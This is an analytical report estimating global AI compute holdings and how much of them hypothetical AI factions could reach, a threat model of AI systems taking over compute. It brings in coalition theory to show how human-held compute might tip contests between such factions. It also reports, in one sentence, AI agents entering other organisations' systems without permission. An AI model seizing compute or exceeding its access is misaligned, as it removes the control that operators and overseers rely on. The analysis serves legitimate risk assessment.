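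Delays are common elsewhere too. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks in 12 percent of all the projects they studied. The share was 25 percent in France and the Netherlands, 18 percent in Japan and 10 percent in India. The most frequent causes were political or regulatory trouble and shortages of money, energy, talent or chips.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share of world AI compute at 5 percent and describes a scenario in which that share triples by 2031. Five percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 1 million H100e. The 5 percent figure is the scenario's starting point, so it deserves less weight than an estimate built from sales. It also describes compute located in Europe, much of which American companies probably own.

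### How much compute governments own themselves

Government-owned chips matter separately because officials could decide how to use them without first compelling a company. The 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips with unlisted owners can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how many chips governments outside China own. Subtracting at least 1 million for the smaller neoclouds, 300,000 for smuggling and 120,000 for Tesla leaves at most about 1.9 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world's stock, for all other owners outside China, including governments.

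Governments must share this remainder with universities and with businesses that run their own AI models, so they probably own only a few percent of the world's compute. Secret government clusters would not raise this upper limit if they use Nvidia chips, because those chips are already counted in Nvidia's sales. Government supercomputers with AMD or Intel chips could raise it somewhat.

State-owned companies make it hard to separate government compute from private compute. The Chinese state controls China Mobile and China Telecom, which both operate data centers. If all of China's official chips counted as government property, the ceiling would rise from 9 to about 14 percent, but private companies own many of those chips.

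Governments also fund many projects they don't fully own. In the study of 775 projects, nearly all the supercomputers were public or public-private, compute clouds were most often public-private, and ordinary data centers were most often private. A government that paid for part of a cluster may have a contract that guarantees it some computing time, but it would still depend on the company that runs the machines to carry out its instructions.

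## Smaller holders and whether their chips can be pooled

Smaller holders' chips are mostly among the 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia hardware with unlisted owners. Subtracting middle estimates for the smaller neoclouds (1.5 million) and for smuggling (950,000), along with Tesla's 120,000, leaves

3.3 − 1.5 − 0.95 − 0.12 ≈ 0.73 million H100e

Governments, universities, hospitals, research institutes and ordinary companies share this remainder, which is just under 4 percent of the world's AI compute. Its size is very uncertain. The lowest estimates for neoclouds and smuggling would raise it to 1.9 million, and the highest would reduce it to zero, which can't be right because some of these holders are known to have clusters.

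Private owners nominally hold far more compute. The world's gaming GPUs, which are not included in counts of AI chips, add up to perhaps 12 million H100e, but very little of that would be usable in a contest between AI factions.

### What companies and universities own

Tesla's figure is for training capacity in September 2025. Epoch AI takes it to cover all of Tesla's research and development, because Tesla's cars run most of their inference on their own hardware. The figure equals about 0.75 percent of the 16 million H100e sold by then. Tesla did not explain how it converted its chips into H100e, and Air Street Press lists Tesla's Cortex cluster at only about 66,000.

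Other disclosed company fleets are smaller. In July 2026 Air Street Press listed 10,000 Blackwells (about 25,000 H100e) at Deutsche Telekom and 4,000 each at SoftBank and the Korean internet company Naver. Deutsche Telekom calls its cluster an industrial AI cloud, so other firms probably use much of it.

University clusters are smaller still. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) reports a training campaign on 192 H100s in the university's Marlowe cluster. Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER has over 100 times as many GPUs. If 1,000 universities each had 192 H100s, together they would hold 192,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the world's stock. Most universities are much poorer than Stanford, so their total is probably lower. Many researchers still use older or consumer hardware. Air Street Press projects that AI papers in 2026 will mention the 2020 A100 about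 15,300 times, the H100 and H200 9,800 times, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, 6,600 times.

Hospitals and independent research institutes rarely publish chip counts. Their chips are part of the 0.73 million, but any separate figure for them would be a guess.

### Gaming cards on paper

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts sales of graphics cards for desktop computers. Quarterly sales rose from 8.7 million in early 2024, according to TechPowerUp, to 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the firm's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. Based on the firm's quarterly figures, about 35 million cards were sold in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. If a card lasts four years, and sales in 2022 and 2023 were similar to those in 2024, about 150 million cards were in use at the end of 2025. The firm's forecasts of the number in use have changed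 a lot, from 119 million for 2028, as TechPowerUp reported, to 193 million for 2030.

Most of these cards are slow by AI standards. The RTX 3060 was the most common card among users of the game store Steam in an April 2026 survey, according to VoxBooster. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 3060 performs about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while an H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.05 H100e. The much more expensive RTX 4090 counts as about 0.33. An average of 0.08 H100e per card seems reasonable because many cards in use are older than the RTX 3060 and many are newer, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

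| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards in use | 120 million | 150 million | 190 million |
| H100e per card | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Total H100e | 6 million | 12 million | 29 million |

Laptops would add to this. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, reports sales of 65 million PC processors that quarter and expects one in four PCs to have a separate GPU. That would be about 16 million GPUs per quarter, compared with 12 million desktop cards, so laptops might raise the number of GPUs by a third. Laptop GPUs are slower, and the high estimate probably covers them.

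Gaming hardware looks even larger when measured by power than by compute. In *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, Zuhair reports Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney's claim that Fortnite players' machines add up to 30 gigawatts, about three times what 15 million H100e need. The game has 110 to 120 million monthly players. At 0.08 H100e each, their machines would amount to about 9 million H100e, and they are never all on at once.

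### Why so little of it is usable

Large models don't fit in the memory of a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB and many cheaper cards have 8 GB, so storing Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would take 21 RTX 4090s or 63 of the 8 GB cards.

The cards would then have to work together over home internet connections. A typical home can upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Chips within one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, more than 10,000 times as much.

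Owners also have to agree to pool their chips. The largest volunteer computing project is Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that it had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, equal to about 0.2 percent of the gaming cards in use today. Payment can attract more hardware. Epoch AI values the machines of the Bitcoin network, whose owners earn money from them, at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of one gigawatt-scale AI data center.

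Finally, nobody can secure millions of home computers. A participant might alter the software or return false results, and an intruder could do the same without the owner noticing. A pool can check the work it receives, but checking takes compute and someone to run it. An AI faction skilled at hacking would make this problem much worse than it is for today's volunteer projects.

### Work that spreads easily

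Inference is easy to spread over many machines if the model fits on each one, because each machine can run its own copy without waiting for the others. A university server with eight H100s can run a fairly large model, and a gaming card can run a small one.

Splitting a model over several machines also works, but it makes each agent slow. Pluralis Research, a decentralized training company, divided a model into seven stages on different machines connected over the internet, with a median round trip of 28 milliseconds. If an agent ran on such a chain, each token would spend about 0.1 seconds in transit, which would limit the agent to about 10 tokens per second even if the chips computed instantly. The chain could still produce a lot of text in total by serving many agents at once. Prime Intellect, another company in the field, has used this approach to generate training data.

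Part of training is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from over 800 machines, which used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The attempts can come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections do little harm. However, INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that this method produces a good model, because Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say decentralized training may not be the cause.

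### Training over the internet

Ordinary training needs fast links because every machine has to exchange its updates with the others at every step. Epoch AI works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Sending and receiving 32 bits for each weight at 60 megabits per second takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training took about 235,000 such steps, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

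Low-communication methods reduce the data that machines must exchange in two ways. With DiLoCo, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything. Compression then makes each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 4,096 × 32 bits to 64 × 14 bits, a factor of 146. Participants kept what they had not sent and added it to later updates. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

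The largest public runs still used very little hardware:

| Run | Weights | Hardware at one time | Approximate H100e | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 112 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 participants with at least 8 B200s each | 340 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the company's | 41 | 63% of a centralized run's output per unit of compute |
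| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five data centers | 15 | About 65% of centralized speed |

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run announced. This can be true only of the number of weights, since Covenant-72B used more than 20 times as much compute. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned now.

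These runs were also less open than they sound. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that taking part in Covenant-72B cost about $50 an hour, which excluded almost everyone. Macrocosmos is a competitor, but its arithmetic is right for eight B200s. Pluralis-8B comes closest to training on home computers. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), each machine needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC, so many of these "consumer GPUs" were probably in rented or professional servers. Only 612 contributors applied over the 40 days, and Pluralis admitted 208. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages of the model itself, along with the server that decided who could join. Anyone who controlled that server could have cut off contributors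 by refusing to renew their credentials.

Keeping the chips busy is only part of the cost. When many machines train separate copies between exchanges, the combined model learns less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI notes that going from one DiLoCo copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, because the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then N copies need

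1.5^(log₈ N)

times the compute of a centralized run. That is 2.25 times for 64 copies and about 6 times for 10,000. No one has tested the formula at anything like 10,000 copies.

### Why pooling does not close the gap

Companies with large fleets can also use decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues argue that hyperscalers would quickly adopt any advance that beat their existing techniques, and would keep their lead because they have more chips. Google DeepMind and Meta did much of the research on decentralized training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Training across a dozen sites linked by dedicated fiber loses much less efficiency than training across thousands of strangers' computers on home broadband.

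The best argument that pooled chips could compete is that decentralized training is growing faster than frontier training. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while frontier training compute had recently grown 5-fold per year. The largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, and at those rates they would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. But judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

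### A discount for dispersed compute

The table gives rough estimates of how much compute people could pool with the owners' consent. "Institutions" means the 0.73 million H100e from above plus Tesla's fleet.

| | On paper (H100e) | Usable for separate inference | Usable in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 850,000 | 425,000 (50%) | 210,000 (25%) |
| Gaming cards | 12 million | 120,000 (1%) | 3,000 (0.02%) |
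| Total as a share of the world's 20 million | 64% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The estimates for institutions are based on a guess that half the owners would lend their chips and an assumption that joint training would waste half of the compute. The formula above gives that loss for about 35 sites, and a more scattered group would lose more.

The estimate for gaming cards assumes that 1 percent of owners take part, five times Folding@home's share, because a crisis or payment might draw more people in. Those 1.5 million cards could run only small models. If one in 20 has at least 24 GB of memory and the speed of an RTX 4090, 75,000 cards, together equal to 25,000 H100e, could join a training run. Each chain of seven cards would hold one copy of the model, making about 10,700 copies, and under the formula their useful compute falls to a sixth. Applying Pluralis-8B's 63 percent efficiency as well leaves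 about 3,000 H100e.

The amount of compute that gaming cards could supply depends mostly on how many owners take part. If 10 percent did, their cards would supply 1.2 million H100e for small models, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. People would struggle to recruit that many volunteers, but a faction that broke into home computers would not need the owners' consent.

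## From ownership to reach: which compute lies outside a given faction

Ownership does not determine which chips a faction could use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of the chips Google had running at the end of 2025.

Estimates of how much compute each AI developer uses are a fair guide to how much compute a faction already runs on, which is part of its reach. Nobody has measured how much more a faction could direct without a contest.

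### What the five largest labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers in December 2025, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 million | 1.251–2.185 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 million | 1.008–2.549 million |
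| Anthropic | 1.190 million | 0.842–1.717 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 million | 0.606–1.638 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 million | 0.551–0.700 million |

These figures count chips that were available to each lab, including any that sat idle.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI thinks this figure very probably covers the computing equipment alone, but allows a 10 percent chance that it includes cooling and other building loads. After small adjustments for rounding and reporting errors, its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's providers added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia had sold them about three months earlier. It splits the power among the chip models, then divides each portion by the watts that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. The result is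 about 890 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million in all.

At typical rental prices, OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 would have rented 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

For Anthropic, the main evidence comes from a competitor. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes how OpenAI used its lead in compute as a selling point. Epoch AI allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100e per megawatt, used 52 percent of the power, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977 per megawatt,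 used the rest:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi campuses, which probably served Anthropic almost exclusively, had about 670,000 H100e at the time. Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible, but its spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI paid. At the same price per H100e, it would have had about 730,000, which is below the range in the table. However, Trainium2s and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI also had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, so the range could be too high or too low.

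Google DeepMind's estimate starts from the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes outside customers who rent chips, but also businesses that use Gemini, DeepMind's family of models. Epoch AI attributes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half to DeepMind:

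3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The researchers admit that both percentages involve significant guesswork. For the cloud half, they reason that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, so its business customers' use of Gemini probably took under a million H100e. For the internal half, they point to the nearly $17 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on shared activities in 2025, mostly AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. DeepMind's true share could be higher than 46 percent. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took roughly 40 percent of Google's compute, which would leave only 6 points for everyone who uses Gemini. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with what Google said about its cloud business.

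Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, shares the company's 1.72 million running H100e with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. Meta then shifted heavily toward frontier AI, and Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52 percent, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

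SpaceXAI's figure consists of 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites and about 61,000 elsewhere, mostly rented. The median in the estimates' documentation is now slightly higher, at 635,000, because it factors in a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next group of chips was already running.

OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind is well within the error of both estimates, but it would probably be larger if measured in agents rather than H100e. The chip mix that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI implies that Blackwells supplied about 63 percent of its compute, while Google had mostly TPUs. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would grow too. Trainium2s supplied about 540,000 of Anthropic's H100e. If the rest of Anthropic's compute had the same chip mix as OpenAI's, converting to agentic capacity at the rough rates of 1.5 for Blackwells and 0.5 for other chips would raise OpenAI's lead from about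 1.5 times to about 2 times.

### The five labs' combined share

Together the five labs used 6.127 million H100e. That is 31 percent of operating compute if all 20 million H100e sold were running immediately, 38 percent if installation took one quarter (16 million operating), and 51 percent if it took two quarters (12 million operating).

The delay adds less uncertainty than this spread suggests, because a longer delay also reduces the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. With no delay, Google's and Meta's whole fleets would have been running, and the five labs would have used about 7.1 million H100e, or 36 percent of 20 million. With a two-quarter delay, they would have used about 5.6 million, or 47 percent of 12 million. Both shares are within ten points of the 38 percent figure.

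Errors in the individual estimates add to this. If the errors were independent, the combined figure would probably lie between about 5 and 7.5 million H100e. The range should be somewhat wider because the estimates for Google and Meta both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the five largest American developers, partly because its researchers know the American industry better. It leaves out other important labs, including Chinese labs and the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon, whose size Epoch AI says it knows little about. The estimates are also nearly a year old. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025.

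### Four ways to draw a faction

How much compute lies outside a faction depends first on what the faction is. The faction could be as small as the copies of one model or as large as everything one government can command.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so they are the AIs most likely to share aims. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If one model had done all of the inference, its copies would have run on about 870,000 H100e. OpenAI served several models at once, so any one of them probably had less. But a lab also runs models as part of its research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, so research compute is becoming harder to separate from compute that runs AI workers.

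A faction made up of **all of one developer's systems** adds the lab's other models and the chips it uses for training and experiments. This assumes that models from the same lab would work together. They may well have similar aims if the lab trained them on similar data with similar methods, but an older model could lose out if a newer one took power, so it might resist.

A faction that controlled the software assigning work to an owner's machines would have the owner's whole fleet, including the chips that outside customers rent as well as those the owner's lab uses. For Google, this would raise the faction's total from 1.6 to 3.4 million H100e.

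Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from a new study of customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Trade data are better evidence than earlier tallies of known supercomputers because they also cover unannounced clusters. Washington could claim authority over about 80 percent if American companies' foreign data centers are included. But a state could rarely direct all the compute under its authority without a struggle. If companies resisted, or if other factions already ran on their machines, the state would have to win a contest before it could use those chips, which by definition puts them outside its reach. The state figures are therefore upper limits on what each state could reach.

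The table gives the outside share for an example of each. The main figures are based on an assumed 16 million H100e running, and the ranges come from varying the installation delay from zero to two quarters.

| Faction | Example | Within reach (H100e) | Outside share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | An OpenAI model that does all of the lab's inference | 0.87 million | 95% | 93–96% |
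| All of one developer's systems | OpenAI | 1.74 million | 89% | 85–91% |
| Everything on one owner's fleet | Google | 3.4 million | 79% | 75–79% |
| Everything under one state | China, by location | 1.6 million | 90% | – |
| Everything under one state | United States, by location | 11.5 million | 28% | – |

The ranges leave out errors in the fleet estimates. If OpenAI had 2.19 million H100e, the top of its range, and only 12 million were running worldwide, 82 percent of that compute would be outside its systems.

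No faction based on a single lab or company comes close to holding most of the world's compute. OpenAI had the most compute of the five labs on these estimates, but a faction of its systems would still face about eight times as much compute as it had. Only a faction that controlled the whole American stock would start with a majority.

### How far away the rest is

Some of the compute outside a faction is harder for it to get than the rest. The table sorts the 16 million H100e by how hard they would be to get for a faction that starts with all of OpenAI's systems.

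| Distance from the faction | Compute (H100e) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already within reach | 1.74 million | Disclosed power |
| Serves the faction's models through another company's cloud | Up to 0.44 million | Estimate from revenue |
| Other chips under the same operators | About 2.2 million | Subtraction of rough estimates |
| Operator relies on the faction's models for its software | Unknown | Guess |
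| Run separately | Unknown | Guess |
| Disconnected from outside networks | Unknown | Guess |

**Another company's cloud.** Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave these servers out, and that including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent. In May 2026 Epoch AI had treated 25 percent as likely and 50 percent as the upper limit. Copies of the faction's model already run on these servers, but OpenAI does not operate the servers and could not switch them to other work. They would give a foothold to a faction made up of the copies themselves, but not to one that depended on OpenAI controlling the servers.

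Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell its Claude models, so its total of 1.19 million H100e already includes those chips. Epoch AI estimates those chips' share of the total from the cut of revenue Anthropic paid the cloud companies, $360 million in 2025. If that was 20 to 40 percent of sales through their clouds, those sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so the chips that served Claude through these clouds made up only about 10 percent of its total.

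**The same operators.** OpenAI's main providers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, had about 4.4 million H100e running if four fifths of Microsoft's and Oracle's chips were installed. Subtracting OpenAI's own use and the compute Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models leaves about 2.2 million. The true remainder is probably somewhat larger, because this estimate assumes that OpenAI rented from nobody else. These chips may be in the same buildings as OpenAI's and under the same management software, with only contracts and access controls separating the customers. If the faction gained all of them, along with the chips that serve its models for Microsoft, its reach would grow from 11 to 27 percent of the world's operating compute.

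A lab inside a large company can have even easier access to compute beyond its own. Google was running about 1.8 million H100e for purposes other than DeepMind, and Meta was running about 800,000 for purposes other than its AI lab. Either company could move these chips to its lab without signing a contract.

**Operators that rely on the faction's models.** A company may run its own data centers but use a rival's model to write and check the software in them. Its independence then depends on how closely its engineers review the work. No one has counted such companies or their chips. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers' clouds all offer models from other developers, but selling a model to customers doesn't show that a company uses it to maintain its own servers. Sales to businesses are also weak evidence. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in that market, then OpenAI,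 then Google, and Epoch AI agrees with the order but not the exact shares. A faction of Anthropic's models would therefore probably have more operators relying on it than a faction of Google's models, even though it would start with less compute.

**Separately run chips** belong to operators that neither host the faction's models nor depend on them. For an American faction, this category probably includes most Chinese-owned chips. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission, so contractual boundaries between operators don't reliably keep AI agents out.

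Some government and research clusters are disconnected from outside networks. Governments outside China probably own only a few percent of the world's compute, and much of that is online. Disconnected chips might make up 1 or 2 percent of operating compute, but no inventory supports this figure. The 4 to 8 million H100e that companies had bought but not installed at the end of 2025 were also disconnected, and could become useful to anyone who managed to power them up.

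The three groups with no data add up to about 11.6 million H100e, nearly three quarters of the total. An analyst can therefore say with some confidence how much compute a faction starts with, but not how much of the rest would stay outside its control for a week.

### Subtracting the rivals

Compute outside one faction may belong to another. Human-held compute is what remains after subtracting every faction's reach:

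human-held share = 1 − (sum of all factions' reach − overlaps) ÷ operating compute

The overlaps matter when one faction controls an owner's fleet and another runs on chips rented from that owner. Suppose one faction has all of Google's fleet and another has all of Anthropic's systems. Some of Anthropic's chips are Google's, so adding the two totals would count them twice. About 650,000 H100e of Anthropic's compute was not Trainium2, and some of that was at Amazon, so the double count would be smaller than that. Both factions could claim the shared chips, but which one could use them would depend on who controlled the machines.

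If all the factions are defined the same way, most of the overlap disappears. With five factions, one for each lab, 14.3 million H100e are outside the reach of OpenAI's systems. The other four labs' systems use 4.4 million of that, which leaves people with 9.9 million, or 62 percent of the world's operating compute. The next table applies the same subtraction to other cases.

| What the factions control | Factions' combined share | Human-held share |
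|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model from each of the five labs | 19% | 81% |
| All systems of each of the five labs | 38% | 62% |
| The five labs' systems, and all compute in China | 48% | 52% |
| Everything in the United States and everything in China | 82% | 18% |
| The whole fleets of the companies that host the five labs, and all compute in China | 88% | 12% |

The top row assumes that every lab ran one model on half of its compute, as OpenAI might have. Half is probably too high for Anthropic. In the bottom row, the factions have everything that the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI own, which is 78 percent of the total. The figure in the row for the two states would fall from 18 to about 10 percent if the US government also took control of American companies' data centers abroad.

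Human-held compute at the end of 2025 therefore ranged from about 12 to 81 percent of the operating total, or from about 10 percent if the United States used its authority abroad. The best starting estimate is 52 to 62 percent. The higher figure excludes Chinese factions, while in the lower one they hold every chip in China, including chips no AI lab uses. Installation delays could move the lower figure to between 43 and 54 percent, and errors in the labs' estimates could move it by about another 7 points. Each additional lab whose systems formed a faction would reduce it.

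Even this estimate depends heavily on the companies that host the labs, whose fleets account for about 40 of the 52 percentage points. People would keep those 40 points only as long as the companies could confine each faction to the machines it already used. Smaller neoclouds, national programs, businesses and research institutions hold the other 12.

Much of the human-held compute is also already in use. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but its list of likely uses includes work by smaller AI developers, openly published language models, image generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. The people who control these chips could use them in a contest between factions only by interrupting work that customers pay for, including, at Meta and Google, the systems behind their advertising income.

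## When a minority share of compute could decide a contest

Let a be the compute of the stronger of two factions, b the compute of the weaker one, and h the human-held compute. If the side with more compute wins, people can decide the contest when

b + h > a

The tipping share is the gap between the two factions' compute, a − b, divided by the world's operating compute. It can be tiny even when both factions are huge, if they are close in size. If the two factions and people hold all the compute, people have enough to tip the contest whenever the stronger faction has less than half.

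### Two worked cases

Suppose one faction has all of OpenAI's systems, with 1.743 million H100e, and another has all of Anthropic's, with 1.190 million. The gap is 0.553 million, or about 3.5 percent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Even if the systems of all five large labs formed factions, people would still hold 9.9 million H100e, and about one-eighteenth of that would close the gap. Google ran about 1.8 million for purposes other than its AI lab. The chips that institutions and gamers might pool, at about 545,000 H100e, would fall just short of closing the gap.

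Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the two labs' compute overlap, although its researchers think Anthropic was almost certainly well behind. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the gap lies between slightly below zero and 1.2 million H100e. At the high end, the tipping share would be 7.5 percent, which is still a small part of the compute people hold.

If a faction's strength depends on how many agents it can run, older chips would close the gap less easily. At the rough conversion rates of 1.5 for Blackwells and 0.5 for other chips, people would need to add 0.64 million H100e of Blackwells or 1.9 million H100e of older chips to close it.

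In the second, much more lopsided case, one faction controls the fleets of all five hyperscalers, which Epoch AI puts at 71 percent of the compute sold, and the other controls China's official 5 percent. People hold at most the remaining 24 percent. If they gave all of it to the weaker faction, that faction would have 29 percent against 71.

This result depends on a single faction having all five fleets. If one faction had Google's 25 percent, another had the other four companies' 46 percent, and a third had China's 5 percent, adding the same 24 points to the Google-based faction would bring it to 49 percent, ahead of the faction with 46 percent.

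The owners of machines that a faction rents can also take compute away from it. Each H100e they switch off narrows the gap by one, and each one they move to the weaker faction narrows it by two. In the first case, OpenAI's providers could equalize the two factions by switching off about a third of the chips OpenAI uses, or by moving about a sixth of them to Anthropic's systems. They could do this only while they still controlled power and access to the machines.

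### How a small party can have as much power as a large one

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of alliances in triads, groups of three parties that may differ in strength. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, quotes its four assumptions:

1. A stronger party can control a weaker one and will try to.
2. Each party would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none.
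3. The strength of an alliance is the sum of its members' strengths.
4. If a stronger party tries to force a weaker one into an alliance that doesn't benefit it, an alliance will form to oppose the attempt.

Caplow's predictions depend on whether the two weaker parties together can beat the strongest:

| Strengths | Example | Predicted alliances |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C, with A less than B + C | 45, 35, 20 | A with C, or B with C |
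| A > B > C, with A equal to B + C | 50, 30, 20 | A with B, or A with C |
| A > B > C, with A more than B + C | 71, 24, 5 | None |

Suppose people are the party with 20 in the first row. The faction with 35 doesn't want to join the one with 45, which would then control it. It would rather join people, since it would be the stronger partner and together they would have 55. The faction with 45 would accept either partner. Both factions therefore want people as an ally, but people would be the weaker partner in either alliance, and by Caplow's first assumption their ally would control them.

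If people help the faction with 35 destroy the one with 45, they are left with a stronger former ally, which may have captured the loser's chips. If they foresee this, they should refuse to help either faction win outright and use their chips to keep the two in balance. The faction with 35 has the same reason not to help the one with 45 eliminate people. A three-way standoff could therefore last as long as every party looks ahead and none grows past half of the total.

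Voting theory offers a way to measure this kind of leverage. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed an index for committees and legislatures. A party's score is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which its votes complete a majority. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes the index as a participant's chance of being the last member a winning coalition needs.

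If three parties hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute, none has a majority alone, but any two do together. Whichever party joins a coalition second completes the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders of joining, so each has a third of the power. Holdings of 49, 48 and 3 percent give the same result. A party with 51 percent completes the majority in every order, so the other two have no power.

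The lawyer John Banzhaf introduced a different measure in 1965. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) defines a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could change the outcome by switching sides. Three parties can vote yes or no in eight combinations. With holdings of 45, 35 and 20, each party can change the outcome in the four combinations where the other two disagree, so the three have equal power by this measure too. A party with 51 would have all the power.

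A third large faction can make a sizable minority powerless. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* lists the votes of each district on the county board of Nassau County, New York, which Banzhaf analyzed with his index. Two districts had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead had 21, and the two smallest had 2 each. Any two of the three largest districts had a majority of the 115 votes. North Hempstead and one of those three fell short even with both of the smallest districts, so North Hempstead could never affect a decision despite having 18 percent of the votes. People with 18 percent of the world's compute could be in the same position against three factions with about a quarter each.

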